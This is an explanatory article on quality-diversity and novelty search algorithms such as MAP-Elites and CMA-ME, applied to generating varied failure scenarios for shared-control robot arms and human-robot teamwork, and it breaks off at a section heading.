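# Quality-diversity and novelty search for generating varied adversary behaviors

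## Searching for many different failures instead of the worst one

Quality-diversity (QD) algorithms are search methods that return a collection of good solutions that all differ from one another, while an ordinary optimizer returns only the best one. They come from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science in which a program improves candidate solutions by copying them with small random changes and keeping the better copies. Their forerunner is novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley first described in 2008 and set out in full in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). Novelty search rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier candidates. The standard QD algorithm, MAP-Elites, also rewards performance. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune gave the first detailed account of it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). *Quality Diversity*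 (2016) presented the family as a new frontier for evolutionary computation, on the view that natural evolution improves many kinds of organism at once, each within its own niche, rather than simply optimizing. According to Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025), uses now range from robotics and engineering to scientific discovery and the red-teaming of large AI models (attacking a model on purpose to find out where it misbehaves).

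When these methods are used for testing, each solution is a way to make a system fail. The system under test is a robot, vehicle or software agent, and it runs in a simulator. A scenario is one complete simulated test, consisting of the environment, the starting conditions and the adversary's behavior. The adversary can be an enemy robot, but it can also be another driver or a simulated person whose actions happen to make the system fail. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a robot arm helps someone steam vegetables. The person pours the boiling water into the sink, and the arm puts the pot back on the stove. The pair does well in a user study. Then the robot goes to a home where the stove is far from the sink, and one day the user forgets to empty the pot. The arm reaches out with the full pot, hits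 its torque limit and drops it. A study with a limited number of rooms and people can easily miss this failure because it requires both an unusual kitchen and an unusual lapse.

### What a tester wants from an adversary

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding failures, including previously unknown kinds; finding the most likely failure; and estimating the probability of failure. A common approach to the first is falsification, in which an optimizer or a learning program searches for inputs that make the system fail. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification tends to converge on one failure, such as the most severe or the most likely, and leave the rest of the space of failures unexplored. Corso,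 Du and colleagues observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find likely failures, tends to return the same types of failure repeatedly.

Suppose a guard robot defends a line, and a simulated intruder robot tries to pass it. The tester can change the intruder's program but not the guard's, and scores each intruder by how many meters it gets past the line before the guard stops it. The search tries to maximize this score, which is called the objective or fitness. The guard has two unrelated faults. It accelerates too slowly to catch a straight sprint, and its tracking software loses a slow intruder that keeps turning. If the sprint gains six meters and the winding approach gains only two, an optimizer will keep refining the sprint. The engineers will receive one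 sprint, or forty nearly identical ones, and the tracking fault will stay in the guard.

They could repair the sprint fault and run the search again. That works if the repair is possible and easy, but the search then finds faults one at a time, each after a redesign, and nobody knows how many remain. If no repair is possible because the guard's motors are too weak, the search keeps returning the sprint. An approach that any cheap intruder can carry out may also matter more than a sprint that only a very fast one can, even if the sprint gains more.

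Restarting the optimizer from many random starting points helps somewhat. Mouret and Clune describe an earlier project on designing soft-bodied walking robots that produced a wide variety of body plans, but only across separate runs. Within each run, the search settled on one design, mostly explored close variants of it, and rarely used a stiff, bone-like material that the researchers had made available and wanted to see used. Restarts produced different designs, but the researchers could not control how those designs differed.

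### Novelty search and the deceptive maze

An optimizer can fail to find even the worst case. It usually makes small changes to good candidates and keeps whatever scores higher, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score even though a much better candidate exists further away. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when the objective steers the search toward such dead ends. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and you have to push them together to open it, which looks like a step backward. Searching for adversaries can be deceptive in the same way. For example, an intruder may have to move away from the line before it can slip past on the guard's blind side, and early versions of this strategy gain no ground.

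Novelty search drops the objective. The tester instead chooses a behavior descriptor, a short list of numbers that say what a candidate did, as opposed to how well it did. The algorithm keeps an archive of past candidates whose behavior was new when they appeared. For each new candidate $x$ it finds the $k$ candidates with the most similar behavior, looking in both the archive and the current population, and takes the average distance to them:

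$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor of $x$, and $\mathrm{dist}$ is the tester's chosen measure of how much two behaviors differ. With $k = 2$ and neighbors at distances 1 and 3, the novelty score is 2. Candidates with high scores become the parents of the next ones, and any candidate that scores above a set threshold enters the archive permanently. The archive keeps the search from drifting back to behavior it has already covered, as a random walk can. Apart from the change of score, the evolutionary algorithm stays the same.

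In the experiment that made the method known, Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to control a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacles, four more gave the rough direction of the goal, and the network used these readings to set the robot's steering and speed. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of scoring the robots. Objective-driven search scored a robot by how close it was to the goal when its time ran out. Novelty search used the robot's final position as its behavior descriptor and scored how far it was from where other robots had ended up. It used the goal only to end the run when a robot came within five units of it. The third method gave every robot a random score. All three used the same settings, a budget of up to 250,000 simulated robots per run, and the same evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, which starts with small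 networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

The mazes contain dead ends close to the goal. In the medium maze, a robot can escape the dead end by making some progress along a harder, winding route. In the hard maze, a robot must pass through areas where it scores much worse than in the dead end to reach the goal.

| Maze | Novelty search | Objective-driven search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
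| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Novelty search was faster on the medium maze, needing an average of 18,274 simulated robots compared with 56,334 for objective-driven search. On the hard maze, objective-driven search did no better than random selection (the paper reports three successes in one place and four in another), so distance to the goal gave the search no useful information there. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still uses the maze as a representative benchmark.

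The bottom row of the table, for the maze with two outer walls removed, matters most to a tester. A robot there could wander into empty space and end somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than objective-driven search, which solved it in 2. An adversary in open air or open water can also keep behaving in new ways that have no bearing on the system under test.

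The descriptor also matters a lot, though its precision matters less than one might expect. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times along its path instead of once at the end, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, the hard maze took no significantly longer to solve. Performance also suffered little when they laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Only the coarsest grids hurt, and a four-by-four grid still led to solutions at about a third of the usual speed. Performance did suffer when the descriptor grouped unrelated behaviors. With distance to the goal as the descriptor, robots in opposite corners of the maze could count as the same, and the success rate fell to 11 runs of 40. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), however, warns that an excessively detailed descriptor can draw the search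 into regions of behavior that are irrelevant to the task. The number of neighbors seems to matter less. The original experiment used 15, and *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that 15 was best on the medium and hard mazes, while 10 gave more successes on a much harder maze.

The maze result is debatable as evidence against objectives in general. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) split the single maze score into many, one for the reward the robot collects in each region of the maze, and chose parents by lexicase selection, which filters candidates on one score after another in random order. With 16 or 64 scores, this outperformed MAP-Elites without any explicit mechanism for keeping the population diverse. Objective-based search may therefore have failed in the original experiment more because its single score was badly chosen than because it used an objective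 at all. This dispute matters less to a tester, who isn't trying to get one robot to one goal. Novelty search also has a shortcoming for testing, because it values an intruder that drives in circles in a far corner as highly as one that defeats the guard, as long as both behaviors are new.

### MAP-Elites, step by step

Bringing the objective back as a single score for all kinds of behavior does not help, because the kind that scores highest crowds out the rest. Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search with local competition, compares each candidate's performance only with that of its 15 nearest neighbors in behavior, so a slow intruder competes with other slow intruders. Mouret and Clune kept local competition but simplified the algorithm. Their method, MAP-Elites, uses a grid as its archive. The tester picks a few descriptors and divides each into ranges, and every combination of ranges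 is a cell. Each cell holds only the best candidate of its kind found so far, called its elite.

In the guard example, the descriptors could be the intruder's speed (slow, medium or fast) and number of turns (0, 1–2, or 3 or more), which gives nine cells. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Seed. Generate a batch of intruders with random parameters, simulate each, and put each into the cell that matches its behavior, keeping the best one where several land in the same cell.
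2. Select. Pick one of the elites in the archive at random, all with equal chance.
3. Vary. Copy its parameters and change the copy slightly, for instance by adding a little random noise to each number.
4. Simulate. Run the scenario with the new intruder and record both how far it got and how it behaved.
5. Place. Find the cell that its measured speed and number of turns point to. This may be a different cell from its parent's.
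6. Replace. If the cell is empty, or its occupant gained less ground, the new intruder takes the cell. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the computing budget runs out. The simulation in step 4 is necessary because nobody can tell from an intruder's parameters how many turns it will make once the guard starts to react. Mouret and Clune note that if a tester could construct an intruder for a given cell directly, MAP-Elites would be unnecessary, and the tester could simply work through the cells one by one.

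Say that six intruders arrive in order. Intruder A is fast, makes no turns and gains 4 meters; its cell is empty, so it becomes an elite. B is also fast and straight but gains 6 meters, and replaces A. C is slow, turns three times or more, gains 2 meters and fills a new cell. D is fast with one or two turns and gains 5 meters, another new cell. E behaves like C but gains only 1 meter, so the algorithm rejects it. F moves at medium speed without turning and gains 3 meters. The archive now looks like this:

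| | No turns | 1–2 turns | 3 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | empty | empty | C, 2 m |
| Medium | F, 3 m | empty | empty |
| Fast | B, 6 m | D, 5 m | empty |

A plain optimizer would report only B. A list of the three highest scores would not be much better, since it would add only D and A, and A is a weaker version of B. The archive also keeps C, which gains little ground but is the only one of the four elites to expose the tracking fault.

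Mouret and Clune give two reasons why a cell may stay empty. Either no candidate with that behavior can exist, or one exists and the search has not found it. Six simulations are too few to tell which reason applies to the five empty cells here. An empty cell is therefore no evidence that the guard is safe against that kind of intruder, and a low score in a filled cell is only the score of the best attack found so far.

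### The formal problem, coverage and QD-score

Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, state the problem that MAP-Elites and its relatives try to solve. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a candidate, $f(\theta)$ its objective value and $b(\theta)$ its behavior descriptor, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of all descriptor values. The task is to find, for every $b$ in $\mathcal{B}$,

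$$\theta^*_b = \arg\max_{\theta} f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b(\theta) = b .$$

The goal is to find the candidate with the highest objective for every kind of behavior. In Nikolaidis's formulation of failure testing, $\theta$ describes the environment and the adversary, and the objective $f$ is typically the negative of the tested system's performance. Descriptors such as speed vary continuously, which would mean solving infinitely many optimization problems, so a grid reduces them to one per cell.

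One could run a separate optimizer for each cell. QD instead searches all the cells together, on the expectation that this is faster because a candidate that is useless for one cell may be a good starting point for another. Mouret and Clune found some support for this when they traced the ancestry of elites. Most elites had parents with fairly similar behavior, but longer lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid. They also cite a separate experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than dedicated searches for those cells did.

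Two numbers summarize an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution, 4/9 in the guard example. Mouret and Clune count only cells that can be filled, which is fairer but requires knowing which cells those are. QD-score is the sum of the objective values of all elites, here 6 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 16. It is a convenient single target because it rises both when the search fills a new cell and when it improves an old one. However, different archives can have the same score, since two elites of 8 meters each would also total 16.

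The average over filled cells can fall even when the archive improves. Adding F to the three filled cells lowered the mean from 4.33 meters to 4. The QD-score also requires nonnegative objective values, as Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*. If an intruder that stopped 3 meters short of the line counted as −3, finding a new kind of intruder could lower the score, so testers shift or rescale the objective first.

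The first systematic comparison came from research outside the field of testing. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina, using connection cost and modularity (how far a network splits into separate parts) as the two descriptors. They compared MAP-Elites with a traditional evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling, giving each method 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites did best on all four of their measures, including the performance of the single best network, which the traditional algorithm was built to maximize. They suspect this is because the task is deceptive. They called the paper a preliminary draft and said they would redo all its experiments, so its numbers deserve less weight than its description of the algorithm.

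### CMA-ME: an adaptive search in place of random mutation

Step 3 of MAP-Elites changes a parent in a random direction. CMA-ME, which Fontaine and colleagues introduced, instead uses the results of earlier candidates to adapt the direction of its changes. It builds on CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a well-established optimizer for problems with continuous parameters. CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters, ranks them by objective, moves the center of the distribution toward the best ones, and stretches the distribution along the directions in which they lay. CMA-ME runs several such searches, called emitters, on one shared archive and changes how candidates are ranked. In the version that Fontaine and colleagues preferred, candidates that filled an empty cell rank first, ordered by objective. Candidates that beat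 an existing elite come next, ordered by how much they beat it by, and the rest are ignored. If the six intruders were one batch, the order would be D, A, F, C and then B, with E left out. B is the strongest attack, but it ranks last of the five because it improves a cell that A had already filled. The next batch would therefore lean toward new kinds of intruder. If a whole batch adds nothing to the archive, the emitter restarts from a randomly chosen elite.

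Fontaine and colleagues used CMA-ME to search for the 104 parameters of a neural network that chooses moves in the digital card game Hearthstone. The descriptors were the average number of cards in hand and the average length of a game. Each trial tested 50,000 networks over 200 games each. CMA-ME filled 28.87 percent of the cells, compared with 21.23 percent for MAP-Elites and 16.49 percent for plain CMA-ES, and its QD-score was more than twice that of MAP-Elites. Its best network won 64.1 percent of games, while the best from MAP-Elites won 48.6 percent. An experiment on a simple mathematical function with 100 parameters suggests that an adaptive distribution helps only when the ranking rewards additions to the archive. Emitters that ranked candidates purely by objective filled 3.20 percent of the cells, compared with 15.60 percent for MAP-Elites, while those that ranked by progress through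 the archive filled between 20 and 29 percent. Plain CMA-ES still found the best single solution on that function, so a tester who wants only the worst case may be better off with it.

### What sets quality-diversity apart from random sampling and multi-objective optimization

A tester can also build an archive by simulating random scenarios and keeping the best in each cell, but variety in the parameters does not carry over to variety in behavior. Nikolaidis gives the example of a scene with many randomly placed objects, where the descriptor is the average distance between them. The average of many random quantities is nearly always close to its expected value, so very crowded and very spread-out scenes practically never come up. If a descriptor is the mean of 100 numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the tester divides that range into ten equal parts, the two middle parts contain more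 than 99.9 percent of all samples. MAP-Elites reaches the outer parts in stages, since a candidate slightly off center can become the parent of one further out.

Random sampling is still a baseline worth running. In the retina experiment it came second in coverage, ahead of novelty search with local competition, a result that Mouret and Clune could not explain. If the samples follow real-world frequencies, the share that end in failure also estimates how often the system will fail. A QD archive can't provide this estimate, because the search favors rare scenarios regardless of how likely they are. Estimating the probability of failure, the last of the survey's three tasks, therefore requires other methods.

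Multi-objective optimization is easier to confuse with QD because it also returns a set. It takes several quantities that the user wants to raise or lower and keeps the Pareto front, which is every candidate for which no other is at least as good on all quantities and better on at least one. Treating descriptors as goals in this way distorts the result. Suppose the tester of the guard asked for intruders that gain many meters, move fast and make few turns. B is the best of the six on every count, so the front consists of B alone. Asking for many turns instead of few would bring back D and C but still drop F, which is slower than B, gains less and turns no more often. QD keeps F because the tester wanted to see medium-speed behavior, whether or not it is an extreme. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues also distinguish QD from multimodal optimization, which looks for all the high peaks of the objective,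 whereas a QD algorithm tries to fill every cell, including those without a peak.

The tester must choose the descriptors beforehand and can use only a few, because each additional one multiplies the number of cells. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis regard this problem as fundamental to archives of this type, and some later designs avoid it by giving up the fixed grid. With ten ranges per descriptor, two descriptors make 100 cells and six make a million. The 50,000 evaluations of a Hearthstone trial could fill at most a twentieth of those million cells. The archive also cannot separate behaviors that differ only in ways the descriptors leave out. For example, intruder A may have got its 4 meters through a blind spot on the guard's left side, a fault unrelated to B's sprint. Both were fast and neither turned, so they shared a cell, and the algorithm discarded A.

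## A simulated human operator who makes a shared-control robot arm fail

In the first case, the adversary is a person trying to cooperate. Under shared autonomy, or shared control, a human operator steers a robot while software assists. Researchers have applied it to robot arms, drones and surgical robots, using inputs that range from joysticks to eye gaze. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) tested shared autonomy on a robot arm that helps someone grasp a bottle on a table. The operator pushes a joystick, and the robot infers which bottle the operator wants and moves toward it. They presented the study at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2021 and published an extended journal version in 2022.

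Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how noisy the operator's input can be before the method fails, and how far apart two bottles must be for the robot to identify which one the operator wants. Searching for the single worst scenario would not help much with these questions. An operator who always pushes the joystick the wrong way will defeat the system, but that failure is easy to find and unlikely to happen.

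### Two ways to share control

They mainly tested hindsight optimization, a method from 2015. The software assigns each bottle a probability of being the operator's goal and updates these probabilities with every joystick input. It assumes that the operator is steering toward the goal about as directly as possible, so an input that points at the left bottle raises the left bottle's probability. The robot then prefers the movement $u$ with the lowest expected cost,

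$$\sum_{g} P(g)\, C_g(x, u),$$

where $P(g)$ is the current probability of bottle $g$, and $C_g(x,u)$ is the estimated cost of getting to that bottle if the arm makes movement $u$ from position $x$. An exact solution would also have to plan for what later inputs might reveal about the goal, which takes too much computation. Hindsight optimization instead works out the cost for each bottle as if the goal were already known, and averages the results. A further term penalizes movements that disagree with the joystick.

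The robot can therefore start to help before it is sure of the goal. If both bottles are equally likely, it can move forward between them. But it can misread a clumsy operator. If the operator drifts toward the wrong bottle on the way to the right one, the robot assigns the wrong bottle a higher probability and starts to pull toward it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose this method because it was widely used and, in their experience, robust. The method also ties inference and planning so closely that testing each alone would not show how the whole system performs.

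The second method, linear policy blending, takes a weighted average of the robot's command and the operator's:

$$u = \alpha\, u_{\text{robot}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{human}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ depends on how confident the robot is about the goal. In the "timid" version, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.6 as confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.8. In the "aggressive" version, the robot takes over completely once its confidence reaches 0.4. Blending can go wrong even when the robot has identified the goal correctly, because the average of two safe movements can be unsafe. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and the robot steers left at 10 centimeters per second while the operator steers right at the same speed. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the arm moves left at only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 centimeters per second and may not clear the obstacle.

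### Scenarios, descriptors and budget

In the main experiment, a scenario with two bottles consists of nine numbers. Four give the bottles' positions within an area of 25 by 20 centimeters, and the other five describe the operator. The simulation draws a straight line from the robot's hand to the bottle the operator wants, places five evenly spaced waypoints along it, and shifts each waypoint sideways by up to 5 centimeters in either direction. The simulated operator steers toward each waypoint in turn, pushing harder the further away it is. Fontaine and Nikolaidis based this behavior on pilot studies in which people's inputs spiked when they corrected the robot's path and faded as the robot took over.

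The objective is the time the robot takes to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds, so a timeout is the highest possible score. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used three behavior descriptors, two at a time:

- Distance between goals is how far the operator's bottle is from the nearest other bottle. It runs from 0 to 32 centimeters, in 25 ranges.
- Human variation measures how far the operator strays from the straight path. It is $\sqrt{d_1^2 + \dots + d_5^2}$, where $d_i$ is the sideways shift of waypoint $i$, and runs from 0 to about 11 centimeters in 100 ranges. An operator who is 3 centimeters off at one waypoint, 4 at another and exact at the rest has a variation of 5.
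- Human rationality is an estimate of how purposeful the inputs look. It uses a standard model in which people choose commands at random but favor those that bring them closer to the goal. A parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly they do so: at 0 the commands are completely random, and at very high values they point straight at the goal. The descriptor is the most probable $\beta$ given the operator's inputs, from 0 to 1,000 in 101 ranges.

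Rationality serves only to classify the inputs. The waypoints still generate them.

MAP-Elites began with 100 random scenarios, and its random changes typically moved bottles by about a centimeter and waypoints by half a centimeter. Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared it with Monte Carlo sampling, which draws every scenario at random from the permitted ranges, and with CMA-ES, the single-objective optimizer on which CMA-ME builds. They sorted the scenarios from both baselines into the same kind of archive to make the results comparable.

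Each trial simulated 10,000 scenarios, which took about 20 minutes on a 64-core processor. The comparison ran five trials for each combination of three methods and three archives, for a total of 450,000 simulations. *Surrogate Assisted Generation* (2023) describes a successor that uses a learned predictor to reduce the number of simulations.

### Results against random sampling and CMA-ES

The table gives averages over five trials, with coverage first and QD-score second.

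| Method | Distance and rationality, 2 bottles | Distance and variation, 2 bottles | Distance and variation, 3 bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 22.3%; 3,464 | 48.4%; 7,782 | 41.9%; 7,586 |
| CMA-ES | 24.8%; 4,540 | 38.9%; 7,422 | 34.5%; 7,265 |
| MAP-Elites | 62.8%; 10,128 | 63.0%; 11,216 | 57.4%; 11,204 |

MAP-Elites had significantly higher coverage and QD-scores than both baselines on all three archives. The 2022 version also tested CMA-ME. According to the *Research Overview* from Nikolaidis's ICAROS Lab at the University of Southern California, CMA-ME and MAP-Elites outperformed Monte Carlo sampling and optimization-based search.

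The advantage in QD-score comes from filling more cells. In the middle column, the average QD-score per filled cell is about 7.6 seconds for CMA-ES, 7.1 for MAP-Elites and 6.4 for Monte Carlo sampling. CMA-ES concentrated on scenarios that slow the robot down and left much of the archive empty.

Monte Carlo sampling did worst on the rationality archive because a single misplaced waypoint is enough to make an operator look irrational, so nearly all of its scenarios landed at the low end of the scale. It also rarely produces an operator who steers almost perfectly, the kind involved in the study's most surprising failure. If all five shifts vary evenly between −5 and +5 centimeters, only about one random scenario in 19,000 has a total variation below 1 centimeter, so a trial of 10,000 is more likely than not to contain none.

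### Three failures and their causes

A timeout could come from a fault in the simulator rather than in the method under test, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed elites from different parts of the archive and looked for the cause in the published code.

The first failure was expected. The operator strays far from the direct path, the robot assigns a higher probability to the wrong bottle, and the arm goes there and stays. When the scenario was replayed with an operator who steered perfectly, the arm reached the right bottle.

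They did not expect the second failure. One bottle stands close behind the other from the robot's position, and the operator steers almost perfectly toward the back one. The arm reaches the front bottle on the way and stops there, even though the operator keeps steering toward the back one.

Both failures have the same two causes. The first is the robot's cost function, which assigns a constant cost while the hand is far from a bottle and a smaller, steadily falling cost once it comes within a fixed distance. This can help the operator line the hand up with the bottle. But when the hand passes close to the wrong bottle, the cost for that bottle suddenly drops far below the cost for the other, and nearly all the probability shifts to it. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the falling part of the cost, the robot reached the right bottle in both scenarios.

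The second cause is that, in this implementation, the arm's final command is effectively the sum of the robot's own command and the operator's. The simulated operator pushes more gently as the hand approaches a waypoint. If the operator commands 1 centimeter per second for each centimeter that remains, and the robot pulls back toward the wrong bottle at 2 centimeters per second, the commands cancel 2 centimeters before the waypoint and the arm stops. Fontaine and Nikolaidis confirmed that pushing the joystick as hard as possible frees the arm, so a real user could always reach the bottle eventually, but would have to push hard against the robot's command.

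They suggest making the distance at which the cost starts to fall proportional to the gap between the bottles. The robot could also be penalized for becoming too certain of one goal, or it could always allow for the possibility that the user has changed their mind. Nikolaidis later cited this work as an example of using generated failures to improve a robot's cost function. The direct check covered the two replayed scenarios, so another search on the repaired software would be needed to find out whether the change removes the other timeouts or causes new ones.

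The third failure is a collision under linear policy blending. Pete Trautman had argued theoretically in 2015 that this method can be unsafe near obstacles. To test this, Fontaine and Nikolaidis placed one obstacle between the robot and a single goal object on a table. They added a third descriptor, whether the arm hit the obstacle, and raised the time limit to 15 seconds. MAP-Elites then generated 20,000 scenarios. With timid blending, the arm collided even when the operator steered almost perfectly. The robot and the operator each had a safe path, but on opposite sides of the obstacle, and the average of the two paths led into the obstacle. When the obstacle and the goal were far enough apart sideways, only a very noisy operator caused a collision.

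Coverage was 69 percent for blending and 47 percent for hindsight optimization. Higher coverage is worse for the tested method here because half of the cells are for scenarios with a collision, so a method that never collides cannot exceed 50 percent. Blending must therefore have filled at least 38 percent of the collision cells. Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute the few collisions under hindsight optimization to lags in the simulator. Blending was also slower in scenarios without a collision, averaging 7.95 seconds compared with 6.70 for hindsight optimization, a difference that agrees with earlier experiments with people.

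However, the setup favored hindsight optimization. There was only one object to grasp, so the robot did not have to infer the operator's goal. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also say that the robot's policy alone determined the arm's motion under hindsight optimization in this experiment, so the operator could not steer the arm into the obstacle. The result supports Trautman's warning about blending, but it is weak evidence that hindsight optimization is safer overall. Even in this setup, hindsight optimization sometimes timed out when the goal was directly behind the obstacle, because the arm wavered between reaching for the object and backing away.

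### Reading the archive as a map

The archive has distance on one axis and human variation on the other, so it shows where hindsight optimization fails. To find out how noisy the input can be at a given distance between bottles, a tester follows that row from low variation to high until the first timeout. The limit depends on the distance. When the bottles are far apart and the operator steers well, the robot finishes quickly. In a later archive for the same kind of task, Nikolaidis found no timeouts once the objects were more than a certain distance apart, however noisy the simulated input was. At shorter distances, timeouts occurred even with almost no noise.

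A single worst case could not show how small an operator error is enough to cause a failure. Every timeout scores the same 10 seconds, so an optimizer cannot rank one above another. It might return an operator who is 5 centimeters off at every waypoint, and the tester would not know whether 1 centimeter would have been enough.

Each cell of the map shows only the slowest scenario that the search found there. A timeout means that at least one scenario with that distance and variation fails, but other arrangements in the same cell may work well. For example, two bottles side by side may cause no trouble at a distance where two bottles in a column do. The first timeout in a row is therefore an upper limit on the noise that the method can handle in every layout at that distance. The true limit may be lower, since 10,000 simulations spread over 2,500 cells average only four per cell.

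Neither distance nor variation records whether the bottles stand in a column, one behind the other, so the map shows timeouts near zero noise but not why they happen. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had to replay the scenarios to find the pattern. They suggest adding a descriptor for alignment and searching again. More generally, they suggest that testers revise their first set of descriptors after seeing the failures. The rationality scale also needs revision, because it has no natural upper end and elites clustered at the limit of 1,000.

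### The simulated operator and real people

Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures on a physical robot arm with real joystick inputs, which shows that these failures are not just products of the simulator. The demonstration was not a user study, so it does not show how often ordinary users would encounter them. They propose a user study as a possible next step, in which researchers would place objects as in the failure scenarios and observe whether participants' actions make the robot fail.

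People may do better than the simulated operator, which follows its waypoints and never learns to push harder when the arm resists. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) found that participants could overcome unhelpful assistance and reach their goal by correcting for the way the system moved. Some of the timeouts in the archive might therefore be only delays if a person were using the joystick, although an annoying delay is still worth fixing.

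The simulated operator also cannot make many of the mistakes people make. It never changes its mind about which bottle it wants, lets go of the joystick or strays by more than 5 centimeters at a waypoint. It is deterministic, so one simulation per scenario is enough. A more realistic operator would act somewhat differently each time. Researchers usually handle this by running each scenario several times and averaging the results, which multiplies the number of simulations. In 2024, Nikolaidis still listed realistic human models as future work, and suggested searching over compact representations of human behavior learned from data.

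A saboteur would require a different model. Fontaine and Nikolaidis could disregard an operator who always steers the wrong way because a cooperative user is unlikely to do that. Someone who wanted the arm to fail would have good reason to do it, and could also adapt to the robot's responses. The archive covers what a well-meaning but clumsy operator might do within narrow limits, so it offers no assurance against sabotage.

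## Human-robot teamwork tested with a learned predictor

Simulating 10,000 shared-control scenarios took only about 20 minutes because none of them lasted more than 10 seconds. Many jobs that people and robots do together take minutes, and a QD search still needs thousands of simulations. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Conference on Robot Learning, 2023), Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues studied a package-labeling job that takes a couple of minutes to simulate. At two minutes each, 10,000 scenarios run one after another would take about two weeks. The researchers therefore trained neural networks as surrogate models, which stand in for the simulator by predicting how a scenario would turn out. The search used these predictions and simulated only the scenarios that looked promising.

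### Three boxes on a shared table

In the simulation, a person and a robot arm process three boxes on an L-shaped table. The person labels the boxes and the robot stamps them, but they cannot work on the same box at once. The simulation ends when every box has a label and a stamp, or after 100 seconds. Each label belongs to a particular box, so the person heads for that box whatever the robot does, but the robot can switch boxes on the way.

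The robot uses hindsight optimization again, this time to stay out of the person's way. It tracks the person's hand and estimates the probability that each box is the person's next goal. For each possible goal, it finds the nearest other box it still has to stamp. It then moves in a weighted average of the directions to these boxes.

A scenario consists of six numbers, the positions of the three boxes. In the main experiments the search does not control the person, who follows a fixed model and moves almost optimally around obstacles. The objective is the time the team takes. Bhatt and colleagues ran separate searches for two archives:

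- Archive I uses the smallest distance between two boxes (5 to 32 centimeters, in 27 ranges) and the highest probability that the robot ever assigned to a wrong box (0.35 to 1, in 65 ranges).
- Archive II uses the length of the robot's path (1 to 5 meters, in 20 ranges) and the total time that either partner spent waiting for a box (0 to 5 seconds, in 50 ranges).

The wrong-box probability separates delays in which the robot misread the person from those in which it read the person correctly. Bhatt and colleagues also repeated the shared-control task from the earlier study, with the same nine parameters and 2,500-cell archive.

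### An inner search on predictions, an outer loop of simulations

The surrogate first uses the scenario's parameters to predict two maps of the workspace, which show where the person and the robot will spend their time. A second network then uses the maps and the parameters to predict the completion time and the two descriptors. According to Nikolaidis, predicting such maps was essential for good performance in the group's earlier work on video games.

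The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Start with an empty surrogate archive and fill it with a QD search that uses only the surrogate's predictions. This is the inner loop.
2. Select some of the scenarios in that archive, repair any impossible arrangements, and simulate them.
3. Place each simulated scenario in a second archive according to its measured results, and add it to the training data.
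4. Retrain the surrogate and return to step 1.

The run stops after 10,000 simulations and outputs the second archive. A bad prediction can therefore waste a simulation but cannot add a false failure to the result.

Bad predictions are common at first because the search looks for extremes. Suppose 1,000 arrangements all take 40 seconds, and the surrogate's predictions scatter around that in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The highest prediction will be about 56 seconds, so the search will pick that arrangement even though it takes no longer than the others. The simulation returns 40 seconds, retraining lowers the prediction, and the next search goes elsewhere. This corrects overestimates faster than underestimates, since an arrangement that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be fast is less likely to be simulated. Searching for an elite in every cell helps somewhat, because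 the search then also picks scenarios from cells where predicted times are low.

The surrogate never became very precise. Bhatt and colleagues tested surrogates from one trial on the scenarios of another. In the shared-workspace task, the predicted completion times were off by a little over 3 seconds on average, and the wrong-box probabilities by 0.08 to 0.09. Only 2 to 4 percent of scenarios in any task landed in the predicted cell, and the average miss was 6 to 11 cells, counted along both axes. The predictions were still useful because scenarios that the surrogate spread across its archive were also spread out in simulation. Nikolaidis adds that emptying the surrogate archive each round is important because each retrained network leads the search to different cells, and together the rounds cover the final archive densely.

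### CMA-MAE and the soft threshold

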